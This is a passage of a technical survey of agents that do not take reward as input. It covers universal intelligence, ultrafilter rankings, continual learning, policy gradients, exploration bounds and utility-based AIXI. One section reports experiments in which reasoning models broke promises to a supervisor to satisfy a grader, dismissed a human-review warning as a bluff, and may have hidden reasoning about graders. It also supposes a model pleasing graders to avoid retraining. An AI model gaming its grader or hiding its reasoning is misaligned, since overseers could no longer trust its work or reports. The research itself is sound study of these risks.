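The reason is the same as in the two-round example. Suppose an environment displays the words "press the green button" and gives a reward of +0.5 when the agent does so. Its dual displays the same words but gives −0.5. The agent presses the green button in both, so the two rewards add up to zero. Longer instructions or a harder task don't change this, because every environment that rewards obedience has a dual that penalizes it equally.

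Telling the agent in words how it is doing does not help either. If the screen shows "well done" after each success, the dual environment shows the same message and then delivers a punishment. An agent that learns a lot from such messages still counts as reward-ignoring.

The same argument applies to the agent that was converted from one framework to the other and back, even if that agent is AIXI. Once AIXI's old rewards are part of the observation and a new number is the official reward, AIXI ignores the official reward and scores 0. It does very well in environments where the new reward always matches the old one, but equally badly in their duals.

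### When the symmetry fails

The result depends on weighting the environments equally. Suppose that in the two-round example the environment where a gives a reward of +0.5 has three quarters of the weight. The agent that always plays a then scores 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, close to the learner's 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. If the weights are reversed, the learner scores 0.25 × 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = −0.125, which is worse than the 0 scored by the agent that always plays b and learns nothing.

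Alexander and Hutter point out that on some asymmetric machines no agent scores 0 or less, because an environment that gives every agent a total reward of +1 has such a short program that it dominates the sum. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a more damaging result with rewards between 0 and 1. For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some choice of universal prior makes it almost the most intelligent policy. Such a prior gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows the chosen policy and gives 0 reward forever after the first departure from it. Almost any agent would then do best to follow that policy. Leike and Hutter regard such priors as unnatural, but there is no agreed definition of a natural one.

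The score of 0 also depends on the scale. With rewards between 0 and 1, replacing r with 1 − r swaps good and bad. Leike and Hutter call it natural to choose a symmetric prior under which an agent that acts at random scores 1/2. An agent that ignores reward would also score 1/2 if each environment and its reversed version had equal weight and never stopped, since its normalised values in the two would add up to 1. In Alexander and Hutter's version, 0 is likewise the midpoint of the scale, and agents that do worse score below it. Legg and Hutter's original version has no punishments, so even a random agent scores above 0, though they ranked it lowest among agents that are not trying to do badly.

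Moving the zero point of the rewards can change which choices are best. Alexander and Hutter mention a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, which a player should never quit, and one that pays between −1 and 0 dollars, which a player should quit at once. The second machine is the first with a dollar subtracted from every payment. If the player can't quit, the subtraction doesn't change which choices are best.

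### Scores below zero

An agent that reliably collects punishments scores below 0, which seems harsh if it does so skilfully. Alexander and Hutter compare it to a person who gets every question wrong on a true-false test, which takes as much knowledge as getting every question right. One might charitably assume that the person's wrong answers were deliberate. On that view, the absolute value of the score is the better measure. This measure would also fit better with the orthogonality thesis, Nick Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.

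Alexander and Hutter call the signed score and its absolute value "two equally valid measures". The signed score measures performance, while the absolute value measures how consistently an agent can push its total reward in either direction. The choice between them doesn't matter for an agent that ignores reward, because it scores 0 on both.

If an agent has a negative score, its owner can make it useful by feeding it rewards with the signs reversed, but the owner first has to know that the score is negative. On some symmetric machines, no program can work this out for every agent. Alexander and Hutter describe an environment that gives a reward of 0.01, waits for the agent to submit a computer program, gives a reward of −0.51 for the submission, runs the program, and gives a reward of 1 if it ever stops. Suppose a machine puts nearly all the weight on this environment and its dual, and an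 agent submits a particular program after receiving +0.01 but does nothing after −0.01. In the first environment, the agent's rewards total +0.5 if the program stops and −0.5 if it doesn't. In the dual, they total −0.01. The agent's score is therefore positive if the program stops and negative if it doesn't, and no general method can determine whether a program stops. Alexander and Hutter leave open whether some other symmetric machine would make the sign computable.

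### Lack of intelligence or limit of the measure?

Arguably, the instruction follower deserves its 0, because in Legg and Hutter's framework an agent learns its goal from the reward. An agent that still presses the green button after a million punishments has missed the connection between pressing it and being punished, which a rat would have noticed.

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, gives a further reason to distrust success without feedback. For any deterministic agent and any one deterministic environment, another agent can get the same total reward while ignoring everything, by reciting the actions the first agent would have taken. Alexander compares this to an IQ test, which is easy to administer with a list of the answers. A high total in one environment is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, so it is sensible to test an agent in environments that reward different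 things.

But the reciting agent fails as soon as the environment changes, while the instruction follower can cope with settings and tasks it has never encountered, as long as someone describes them. A measure that gives both of them 0, along with an agent that acts at random, can't distinguish them. It leaves out every ability that an agent exercises through its observations alone.

A different choice of machine could make the score reflect some of those abilities. Alexander and Hutter suggest measuring chess intelligence with a machine on which chess environments have short programs. But if that machine is symmetric, a champion that ignores rewards still scores 0, because it also wins in the environments that punish winning. It gets credit only if the test favours environments that reward winning. Similarly, the instruction follower would score very well on a test made up of environments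 that reward obedience. Such tests are reasonable, but they assume a goal in advance.

Agents that score 0 may differ in other cases too. *Explicit Legg-Hutter intelligence calculations which suggest non-Archimedean intelligence* generalises Alexander and Hutter's result and describes a version of the measure in which certain agents all score 0, even though some outperform others in a certain sense. The paradox disappears if scores can be hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely small and infinitely large numbers as well as the ordinary ones.

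The round-trip agent is the best evidence that the measure has a limit. Its score can fall from the maximum to 0 when a different number becomes the official reward, even though its behaviour is still the same function of the same information. A score of 0 fairly reflects how well an agent learns from the reward signal what to aim for, but it is poor evidence about what else the agent can do.

### Whether rankings survive a change of framework

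Alexander and Pedersen define a framework as a set of agents, a set of environments, and a function that gives each agent's expected total reward in each environment. Theorists often treat the details of a framework as a matter of taste. Alexander and Pedersen ask whether an agent that ranks above another in one framework still ranks above it when both are converted to a different framework.

They imagine a laboratory that wants to use agents built for an old framework in a new one. A conversion turns each old agent into a new agent and each new environment into an old environment. It is faithful if the converted agents rank the same in every new environment as the originals do in the corresponding old one. For example, if the old framework allows all whole-number rewards and the new one allows only even numbers, the laboratory can wrap each old agent in a layer that halves rewards before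 the agent receives them, and wrap each new environment in a layer that halves the rewards it gives. This conversion is faithful because halving every reward doesn't change how the agents rank.

That settles rankings within one environment at a time. To combine environments, Alexander and Pedersen would have liked to use universal intelligence, but they could not prove that conversions preserve it. They use the voting method from Alexander's 2019 paper instead. Each environment votes for whichever agent earns more there, or for a tie, and the size of the margin doesn't matter. A rule called an ultrafilter specifies which sets of environments are large enough to win. It has four conditions:

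- The empty set never wins.
- Adding voters to a winning set never makes it lose.
- For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others wins.
- If two sets win, the environments they have in common also form a winning set.

The last condition guarantees that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C, though it would be odd in an ordinary election. If there were only finitely many environments, one environment would decide every vote under these conditions, so the method needs infinitely many. Alexander and Pedersen prove that a faithful conversion preserves the voting ranking, provided that the winning sets in the old framework come from those in the new one.

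Alexander and Pedersen then compare four frameworks that differ only in whether the agents can act at random and whether the environments can. There are twelve possible conversions from one framework to another. They report that five exist and seven do not, and that no two frameworks convert into each other. Their argument relies on rewards in these frameworks being whole numbers. A deterministic agent in a deterministic environment always gets a whole-number total. Agents that can act at random can have expected totals of 0.1, 0.11, 0.111 and so on, all below 0.5, but an endless rising sequence of whole numbers eventually passes every whole number. They do not know whether the result holds for fractional rewards.

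The negative half of this result has a gap. Some of the proofs compare one agent's totals in two different environments, but the definition of a faithful conversion only compares two agents in the same environment. The theorem rules out any faithful conversion from the fully deterministic framework to the fully random one, yet the definition as written allows a contrived one that keeps only each agent's first action. A stricter definition that also compared totals across environments would close the gap, and the five conversions already found would still satisfy it.

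The preservation theorem also applies to the deletion rule. Suppose that in the old framework an examiner records rewards but hides them from the agents, and that the new framework is an ordinary reward framework. We convert each agent by having it delete the rewards, and each environment by hiding them. Every total stays the same, so the conversion is faithful and the voting ranking is preserved. Folding rewards into observations also preserves the ranking if we keep the function that recovers them. Without that function there are no totals to compare. Much the same is true of a framework whose only reward is 0, which Alexander and Pedersen give as an obvious example of a weaker framework.

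A reward-free agent therefore scores 0 because each environment and its dual have equal weight, not because rewards were deleted. Equal weights would also give it a score of 0 in the examiner's framework. Under voting, two such agents need not tie. The environments that favour always playing a over always playing b have duals that favour b, and the two sets can't both win. Unless the environments in which the agents tie win the vote, one agent ranks above the other. Which one depends on the ultrafilter, and it is impossible to write down an explicit ultrafilter in which no single environment decides the result.

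## Learning when reward is not an input

An agent, in the sense used here, is a fixed function whose input is the history. This leaves room for learning because the history grows at every step, so the agent can act differently on its hundredth step than on its first.

### A basis and a learning rule

In their 2023 paper, Abel and colleagues describe learning as a search through simpler agents. They start with a basis, which can be any non-empty set of agents. After each history, a learning rule picks one member of the basis, and that member supplies the next action. The basis and the rule together form a larger agent, because the history determines which member acts and what it does.

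Suppose the basis contains just "always L" and "always R". The rule picks "always R" if the observation 1 has been more frequent than 0 so far, and "always L" otherwise. If the first four observations are 1, 1, 0 and 0, the agent behaves as follows:

| History | Number of 0s | Number of 1s | Next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | L |
| L1 | 0 | 1 | R |
| L1 R1 | 0 | 2 | R |
| L1 R1 R0 | 1 | 2 | R |
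| L1 R1 R0 R0 | 2 | 2 | L |

The latest observation is 0 in both of the last two rows, but the agent plays R after the first history and L after the second, because the 1s have lost their lead by the second. The agent's rule does not use reward. If playing R is a bet that the next observation will be 1, the rule is sensible when correct bets win money and bad when they lose it, but the agent is the same function either way.

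### Settling and switching

An agent stops searching the basis, or "reaches" it in the paper's terms, if after some possible history it matches the same base agent in every possible continuation. An agent that switches between base agents and never reaches the basis is a continual learning agent relative to that basis.

The agent in the table settles in an environment that always returns 1, where it plays L once and R forever after. It never settles in an environment that alternates between 1 and 0, because the 1s keep gaining and losing the lead, so the agent alternates between L and R forever. If a biased coin returns 1 with probability 0.7, the 1s will eventually pull ahead for good with probability one, and the agent will stop switching. But a long enough run of 0s is always possible, and the definition covers every possible continuation, so strictly speaking the agent never settles.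 Abel and colleagues mention probabilistic variants of the definition, which could count this agent as settled.

The answer also depends on the basis. If the basis included an agent that alternates between L and R, the agent in the alternating environment would match it from the start. Abel and colleagues prove that, for any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that don't contain the agent but let us describe it as switching between their members. For example, suppose a basis contains one agent that plays L on odd steps and R on even steps, and another that does the opposite. Switching between them at every step can produce L forever, so relative to this basis "always L" is a continual learning agent, although it never does anything new.

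Abel and colleagues conjecture that any definition of continual learning will depend on an arbitrary reference point of this kind. In practice, they say, the designer's choices narrow the options. For a neural network of a given size, each setting of the weights is a base agent, and the training method is the learning rule. This is a fair defence for systems that somebody built, but it doesn't help with an agent known only by its behaviour.

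None of these definitions needs a measure of performance. Abel and colleagues need one only to define the continual reinforcement learning problem, in which all the best agents keep switching, because agents can't be ranked without a measure. In one of their examples, the environment contains ten hidden decision processes, and at each step there is a 0.001 chance that the active one changes. They ran two versions of Q-learning, a standard method for estimating how much reward each action will bring. One version kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, while the other gradually stopped. The version that kept learning did better on average over 250 runs.

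In their other example, the agent labels a series of objects, and each observation includes the correct label for the previous object. The reward is +1 for a correct label and −1 for a wrong one. The agent doesn't need to receive the reward, because it can work out the reward by comparing its own label with the correct one it sees next.

### Training a network with a score it never receives

Reward can also shape a system without ever reaching the system's inputs, as with the laundry-folding robots whose laboratory sensors stay behind after training. A common way to train such systems is the policy-gradient method. Ringer (2022), in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”*, breaks it into three stages:

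1. The network acts, usually over many separate episodes.
2. A reward function outside the network scores the actions.
3. A training algorithm changes the network's weights so that good actions become more likely and bad ones less likely.

For a network with a single weight θ, the simplest form of the third stage is

new θ = old θ + step size × score × slope

The slope is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability rises as θ increases. Suppose the network plays R with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). When θ is 0, this probability and the slope for R are both 0.5. With a step size of 1, playing R and scoring +1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability of R to about 0.62. A score of −1 would instead lower θ to −0.5 and the probability to about 0.38.

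The network never receives the +1 or the −1. On the next run it may get the same input as before, and it acts differently only because its weight has changed. Practical systems have billions of weights and usually compare each score with an average, but in the basic method the score still takes effect at the third stage.

### Two boundaries

Whether this agent uses reward depends on what counts as part of it. If the agent is the network alone, the update replaces one agent with another. The first plays R with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.62, and neither has rewards in its history.

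If the agent is the network together with its training process, there is only one agent throughout, and its history includes the score. After playing R, it plays R again with probability 0.62 if it received +1 and 0.38 if it received −1, so its behaviour depends on reward. Abel and colleagues would call each setting of θ a base agent and the update formula the learning rule. The learning rule uses reward to choose between base agents that do not take reward as an input.

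Alexander and Hutter's symmetric version of universal intelligence would give the network alone a score of 0, whatever its weights, but could give the network and its training process together a positive score. Both scores would be correct because they measure different functions. The formal definition of an agent applies equally to both, although someone who wants to know what a finished product will do usually cares about the network alone.

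Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large collection of text. This stage uses no reward, and the model's predictions don't affect what text comes next. The trained model is a function from the text so far to a probability distribution over the next token, which has the same form as an agent.

Developers then continue with reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a reasoning model as a policy whose history is the text so far and whose action may be a token, a tool call, a proof step or a program edit. The model writes a complete answer, a verifier scores it, and the training algorithm makes successful answers more likely. Because the algorithm uses that single score to adjust the choice of every token, it may also strengthen useless steps that happened to come before a correct answer.

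Reward is an input only in the second stage, and only if the boundary is drawn wider than the network alone. After release, the weights are often fixed, but the model can still learn from the growing text of a conversation, as the agent in the table learned from its observations. That text may include test results, marks out of ten or a description of how somebody will grade the answer, so the network can receive information about reward even when it does not receive the reward itself.

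### Selection or incentive

Ringer and Alex Turner both argued in 2022 that many people misunderstood what reward does to a trained system. Ringer compared reinforcement learning to breeding dogs that sit when asked and killing those that don't. This eventually produces a dog that sits on command, though no dog has ever been given a biscuit. In the same way, reward selects the network's weights, but the network never receives it. Ringer concluded that a network might learn to pursue a goal, but not the goal of getting more reward.

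One of Ringer's examples is an agent trained to play the video game CoinRun. It earned reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin to the left, the agent still went right. Training had favoured both "go to the coin" and "go right", because the two had always earned the same reward.

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) asked readers to imagine a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and grabbing it. If the robot later finds out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because training has never strengthened thoughts about the button. Turner allowed that some agents would come to value reward, but argued that selecting agents for high reward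 is not enough to show that they value it. Evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce animals whose main aim is to maximise it.

Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods and accepted that AIXI is explicitly a reward maximiser. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, a system that plans by searching for actions with high predicted reward uses an estimate of reward whenever it acts.

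The fact that a network never receives its reward as an input is also a weak reason to conclude that it can't aim at reward. A student who never gets marks back can still write what the examiner wants to read, and a network can do the same if it has some knowledge of how its trainers score it. A language model's pretraining text may discuss reinforcement learning and graders, so the model may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not yet analysed the effect of starting with a pretrained language model.

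Ringer thought it obvious that training would favour a model with an internal goal closely correlated with reward. A reader's comment on Ringer's post gives another reason to doubt that training will produce a reward-seeking model. Training changes weights gradually, so if all the models similar to the current one score badly, the training algorithm may never reach a distant model that would score well.

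### Evidence from trained models

Recent experiments show that some networks act on beliefs about their graders, even though no reward appears in their inputs. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task while company leaders preferred honesty. In the other's, these preferences were swapped.

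They then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if its documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. This suggests that reinforcement learning had made the model more sensitive to what it believed the grader would reward.

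The design required the grader and the leaders to have opposite preferences. In preliminary tests that included only one party's preferences, models inferred that the other parties wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour didn't reveal whom the model was following. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or company leaders. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

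The result shows that a network's behaviour can depend on reward even when reward is not an input. It doesn't settle Turner's narrower claim that trained agents will not value reward above all else. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can have only one. In the promise experiment, the condition that produced the most broken promises didn't force this choice, because finishing the task also pleased the grader. A model might also please its grader to serve another goal, such as avoiding further changes to its weights, and the method of Højmark and colleagues doesn't distinguish this from valuing approval for its own sake.

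*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* gives a model a hint that a certain kind of number would earn reward, which conflicts with its instructions. The late version of o3 followed the hint more often than either the early version or the released model. It sometimes did so even when the hint was written in an obscure programming language, or when the prompt warned that humans would review the reasoning of any model that exploited the hint. In its reasoning, the model sometimes dismissed that warning as a bluff, so even this behaviour is hard to interpret.

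Models also write about grading without any such prompting. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that o3's reasoning mentioned rewards, graders and oversight increasingly often during reinforcement learning, even on tasks where the reasoning did not get longer. Later alignment training reduced the share of answers with such reasoning only from 62.1% to 58.3% on one impossible coding task, but from 54.9% to 2.7% in a test of whether the model would falsify a log. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model in the log test had stopped reasoning this way or had only stopped writing it down. Such reasoning was rare in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

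According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, awareness of a grader grew during training, was lower in deployment and did not always show up in the model's written reasoning, so what a model writes is an incomplete guide to that awareness. Højmark and colleagues describe a test in which researchers suppressed Fable 5's internal representation of the grader. This changed the model's behaviour and lowered the reward it earned in training, which suggests that the representation was affecting its actions.

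Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for representations of reward inside smaller models. Before a model began its answer, fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer were enough to predict whether the answer would be correct. In one model, they switched off the 1% of neurons most useful for this prediction, one layer at a time. Accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 75.2% to an average of 20.3% across four layers, while switching off random neurons left it at 74.6%. Xu and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons. Since the reward in this study was a correct answer, the neurons may represent the model's chance of being right, which a model could track without any desire for approval.

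### Exploring before the reward is known

An agent can also learn before anyone has chosen a reward. In reward-free exploration, it first explores an unfamiliar environment that gives no reward. Someone then reveals a reward function, and the agent must find a good way to act without further exploration. Unlike the agent in the coin game with hidden winnings, which could never find out its goal, this agent learns its goal before it has to perform.

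In *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, Ridel and Cohen (2026) study the problem in a Markov decision process with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The effects of an action may vary from one step of an episode to the next. The agent explores for K episodes and sees only states and actions. It then receives a reward function that gives between 0 and 1 at each step, and must return a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. They ask how large K must be for the agent to succeed with high probability, whatever the reward function is.

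Ignoring constants and logarithms, the answer is

H³S²A / ε²

In 2020, Jin and colleagues gave an algorithm whose bound had a factor of H⁵, which Ménard and colleagues reduced to H³ the following year. Ridel and Cohen proved that no algorithm can do fundamentally better. Halving the permitted error or doubling the number of states therefore requires about four times as many episodes.

The number of states is squared because the reward could be anything. For each state and action, the agent has to estimate the probabilities of all S possible next states, and a later reward might depend on any it estimated badly. In the related problem of reward-agnostic exploration, the reward comes from a limited set known in advance, and the leading term falls to H³SA/ε². This matches the known lower bound for finding the best policy for a single reward.

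With 100 states, the saving is a factor of 100, but only at high accuracy. Ridel and Cohen's guarantee for the easier problem has a second term, H⁴S²A/ε, which is larger than the first unless ε is below 1/(HS). For 100 states and episodes of ten steps, the error must be below 0.001 in a total reward of up to 10. The previous best guarantee had a far larger second term. With four actions, it would have reached the optimal rate only for errors below about one in 60 billion.

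Their algorithm is "reward-free" only in the sense that the environment supplies no reward during exploration. The algorithm generates artificial rewards that lead it to cover as much of the environment as it can, then follows the resulting exploration policy to estimate the effects of each action. Once the real reward is given, it plans with those estimates and subtracts a penalty for actions it has rarely tried.

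### Acting at once on a new reward

Zero-shot reinforcement learning also rules out most of the planning that follows exploration. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) defines it as requiring an agent to act well on a new reward function without further training, explicit planning or much computation. The agent therefore has to prepare its possible behaviours in advance.

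An agent can prepare for a reward it has not yet been given by storing a successor representation, which records how often a policy is expected to visit each state, with later visits counting for less. Suppose each step of delay halves the weight of a visit. A policy that goes from state A to B and then stays in C has discounted visits of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. A policy that stays in A has 2, 0 and 0. When a reward is given, the agent finds each policy's value by multiplying each state's discounted visits by its reward and adding the results. If C has a reward of 1 and the other states have 0, the first policy is worth 0.5 and the second 0, so the agent should go to C. If only A has a reward of 1, the values are 1 and 2, so the agent should stay in A.

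The agent can choose only among the policies it has stored. If only B has a reward of 1, the better of the two policies is worth 0.5, but moving to B and staying there would be worth 1, if the environment allows it. Storing more policies helps, but comparing them takes longer, and Di Ventura and colleagues say it is unclear when such a search stops being zero-shot.

Other methods train the agent on random reward functions that carry no information about the later tasks. Di Ventura and colleagues call this approach pseudo reward-free. The agent learns to act on a description of a reward function that it receives as an input, so it can pursue a new goal from the first step, before it has collected any reward.

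## Utility functions on histories in place of reward

An agent that starts with a description of its goal doesn't need rewards to find out what the goal is. Several theorists have built this idea into AIXI. They keep its beliefs, which come from the universal prior, and its way of planning, but they replace the sum of future rewards with a utility function u that assigns a number to the whole history. If percepts contain only observations, AIXI's rule becomes

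aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘ) u(a₁o₁ … aₘoₘ) × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

In the Two Coins Game, for example, the environment could show the agent only the number of heads. A designer who wants correct guesses can let u be the number of rounds in which the guess matches the observation. The agent can calculate this from its own history, so it doesn't need to be given a reward. A designer who wants wrong guesses can write a different u without changing the environment. The problem of the hidden score doesn't arise, because the two goals belong to two different agents.

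### Proposals from 2012

*Universal agents and utility functions* (2012), by a writer called Anja, replaces reward with a utility function on histories. Anja compared AIXI to someone trying to push up bars on a screen without connecting them to anything in the world, and hoped that a utility function would direct the agent's efforts at the world.

In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen (2012) replied that utility functions on histories are still too limited. A history contains only what the agent does and observes, so a utility function on histories assigns the same utility to two worlds that look the same to the agent. Mennen instead proposed a utility function U(q, actions), where q is the program that runs the world. The program and the agent's actions together determine everything that happens, including events the agent never sees. In AIXI's rule, U goes inside the sum over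 programs, so each program has its own utility as well as its own weight.

Suppose two programs fit the history so far. A lamp in a locked room is on in the program with 80% of the weight and off in the other. If U is 1 when the lamp is on and 0 when it is off, the agent's expected utility is 0.8. This average is a function of the history, because the history determines which programs still fit. A utility function on histories can therefore take account of things the agent can't observe, as long as it uses a model of the world. The model may still be wrong about the lamp, because a program can predict every observation correctly and misrepresent what is in the room.

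*Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (Hibbard, 2012) builds utility functions by this kind of averaging. The agent finds the most probable model of its environment, and the utility of a history is an average over the hidden states that the model allows. The utility function rates the history at every step, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of the ratings. A reward maximiser like Hutter's is the special case in which the observation contains a reward and the rating is the latest reward.

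### The general definition

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, gives what they believe is the first rigorous treatment of a broad class of utility functions for AIXI. They wanted a goal that users could specify, partly because a reward maximiser might seek power at its creators' expense whatever rewards they chose. The definition works as follows:

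- The utility function u assigns a nonnegative number to every history, finite or infinite, and must be continuous in a sense explained below.
- The agent's beliefs are a mixture of all the environments in AIXI's hypothesis class, where an environment ν has weight 2^(−K(ν)).
- A policy π and these beliefs together determine how likely each infinite history is, and how likely it is that the interaction stops after any given finite one.
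- The value of π is the average of u under these probabilities.

Utility-based AIXI is a policy with the highest value. Its definition has no final step m because the utility function u can assign a number to an entire infinite history.

To recover ordinary AIXI, put a reward in every percept and let

u = γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …

where the weights γ₁, γ₂ and so on have a finite sum. If the history stops early, so does the sum. But nothing in the definition requires a reward, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that one can do away with rewards completely and let environments produce only observations. The definition also covers agents that value information for its own sake. Existing axioms for when preferences reduce to a sum of rewards are of limited help here, since they typically rely on Markov assumptions that don't hold for general histories.

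### Goals with no best policy

For some utility functions, no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions, 0 and 1, in which utility depends only on when the agent first takes action 1. If it does so at step t, its utility is 1 − 1/t, so acting at step 1 gives 0, step 2 gives 0.5, and step 100 gives 0.99. Whatever step the agent chooses, waiting one more step would have given more. But an agent that always waits gets 0, the lowest possible utility.

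Mennen had used essentially the same example in 2012. His formula compares actions by how close the agent could still get to the highest possible utility after taking each one. After waiting, the agent can always still achieve a utility arbitrarily close to 1, so an agent that followed the formula would wait forever.

Both papers avoid the problem by assuming that the utility function is continuous, which means that as any history unfolds, the gap between the highest and lowest utilities still possible shrinks to zero. Discounted reward meets this condition. For example, if rewards are between 0 and 1 and have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, everything after the tenth step can add at most 1/1,024. The utility function in the waiting game is not continuous, because even after a million steps of waiting, the agent could still end up with 0 or with almost 1.

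If u is continuous, a best policy exists. Some infinite list of policies has values that approach the upper limit. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many policies on the list share a first action. Infinitely many of those also respond in the same way to each possible first percept, and so on. These shared choices define a limiting policy. Because u is continuous, the value of this policy is the limit of the values on the list, so it is the best possible. Continuity fails in the waiting game, where "act at step 2", "act at step 3" and so on have "never act" as their limit. Their values rise towards 1, but "never act" is worth 0.

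Continuity rules out some goals that people might want. Suppose a history has utility 1 if a reactor never melts down and 0 if it ever does. A meltdown remains possible after any number of safe steps, so this utility function isn't continuous, although it may still have a best policy in a particular environment. Subtracting only 2^(−t) for a meltdown at step t would restore continuity, but a late meltdown would then hardly matter.

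Mennen suggests a fallback for discontinuous utility functions. The agent chooses a tiny loss it is willing to accept, picks a policy whose utility is within that amount of the upper limit, and follows it forever. In the waiting game, an agent willing to lose 0.01 could plan to act at step 200, for a utility of 0.995. It would have to stick to the plan, though, because at step 200 it would still do slightly better by waiting until step 201.

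### Histories that stop

AIXI's hypotheses include programs that eventually stop producing percepts, perhaps because they are stuck in a loop. One can't simply remove them, since no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program will keep producing output. Suppose that, after a certain history, the agent's hypotheses together give probability 0.5 to the observation 0 and 0.3 to the observation 1. The missing 0.2, called the semimeasure loss, comes from hypotheses that have stopped producing percepts.

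A utility function on infinite histories doesn't assign a value to a history that stops early. This gap is easy to overlook with rewards, because if a history stops after ten steps, one can add up the ten rewards. But if the utility function u rates the result of a chess game, a history that stops after ten moves has no rating until someone chooses one.

Even when they used rewards, theorists had to choose how to value histories that stop early. AIXI's original rule includes only programs that produce percepts up to step m, so a program that gives high rewards for fifty steps and then stops before m contributes nothing. The later recursive value function counts the rewards the agent receives before the history stops. Wyeth explains in *I “invented” semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory* that the research began with this small technical difference.

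### Stopping as death

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) interprets the missing 0.2 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. The agent acts only after it receives a percept, so if no percept arrives, it never acts again. The paper proves that, for an agent that maximises reward, dying is equivalent to entering a state it can never leave, where every reward is 0.

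This implicit reward of zero makes dying like quitting one of Alexander and Hutter's slot machines. An agent that would receive 0.4 at every step prefers to stay alive, but if we subtract 1 from every reward, it prefers to die. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that negative rewards could be a safety mechanism, because an agent might destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, but they concede that a suicidal agent would be dangerous too.

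They also show that AIXI becomes more confident of its survival the longer it lives, whatever the true risk. Suppose an agent initially gives even odds to a world with a 10% risk of death at each step and an otherwise identical world with no risk. In the risky world, its chance of surviving 20 steps is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If it survives them, its probability for the risky world falls from 50% to about 11%. It can never observe its own death, which is the only event that would favour the risky world. But an agent that stays away from a cliff never gets evidence that jumping is safe, so it can go on believing that a jump would kill it.

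If a utility function is defined on finite as well as infinite histories, the designer has to decide explicitly what each way of dying is worth, and can make some deaths better than others. Adding the same constant to every utility, including those of histories that end, then changes no decisions.

### Stopping as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. On this reading, something will happen next, but some hypotheses have failed to predict what. The probability of observing 0 could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and that of observing 1 anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. The agent's beliefs then form a credal set, which contains every probability distribution that can be made by dividing the missing probability between the two observations.

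A set of distributions gives a range of expected utilities, so the agent needs a rule for choosing between policies. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which here equals the lowest expected utility in the range. Suppose the history will be worth 1 if the next observation is 0, and 3 if it is 1. The worst case assigns all of the missing probability to 0:

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6

If stopping meant death, with a utility of 0, the answer would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.4.

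The formal definition looks rather different. For a nonnegative utility function, it is

∮ u dν = ∫₀^∞ ν(u ≥ b) db

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the beliefs guarantee to utilities of at least b. In the example, utility is certain to be at least 1, which contributes 1. For levels between 1 and 3, the guaranteed probability is 0.3, which contributes 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The total is again 1.6.

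An agent using this rule picks the policy with the best worst case. Wyeth describes the agent as playing against a malevolent character called Murphy, who can distribute the missing probability among the possible continuations of the history but can't change any other probabilities.

If rewards can be 0 but never negative, the worst Murphy can do to the agent is give it a reward of 0 at every later step, which yields the same total as if the agent had died. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in this case the Choquet integral of discounted reward equals the recursive value function, so the two readings give the same value when rewards are between 0 and 1, as they usually are.

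### The perilous environment

The difference matters in what Wyeth and Hutter call the "perilous" environment. At each step, the agent chooses action 1 or action 2 and receives a reward equal to the number it chose. Action 1 is safe, but action 2 has a 1/2 chance of ending the history before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has weight 2^(−t).

An agent that always chooses action 1 gets a value of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 on either reading, because its history never stops. An agent that always chooses action 2 receives its first reward with probability 1/2, its second with probability 1/4, and so on. If stopping is death, its value is

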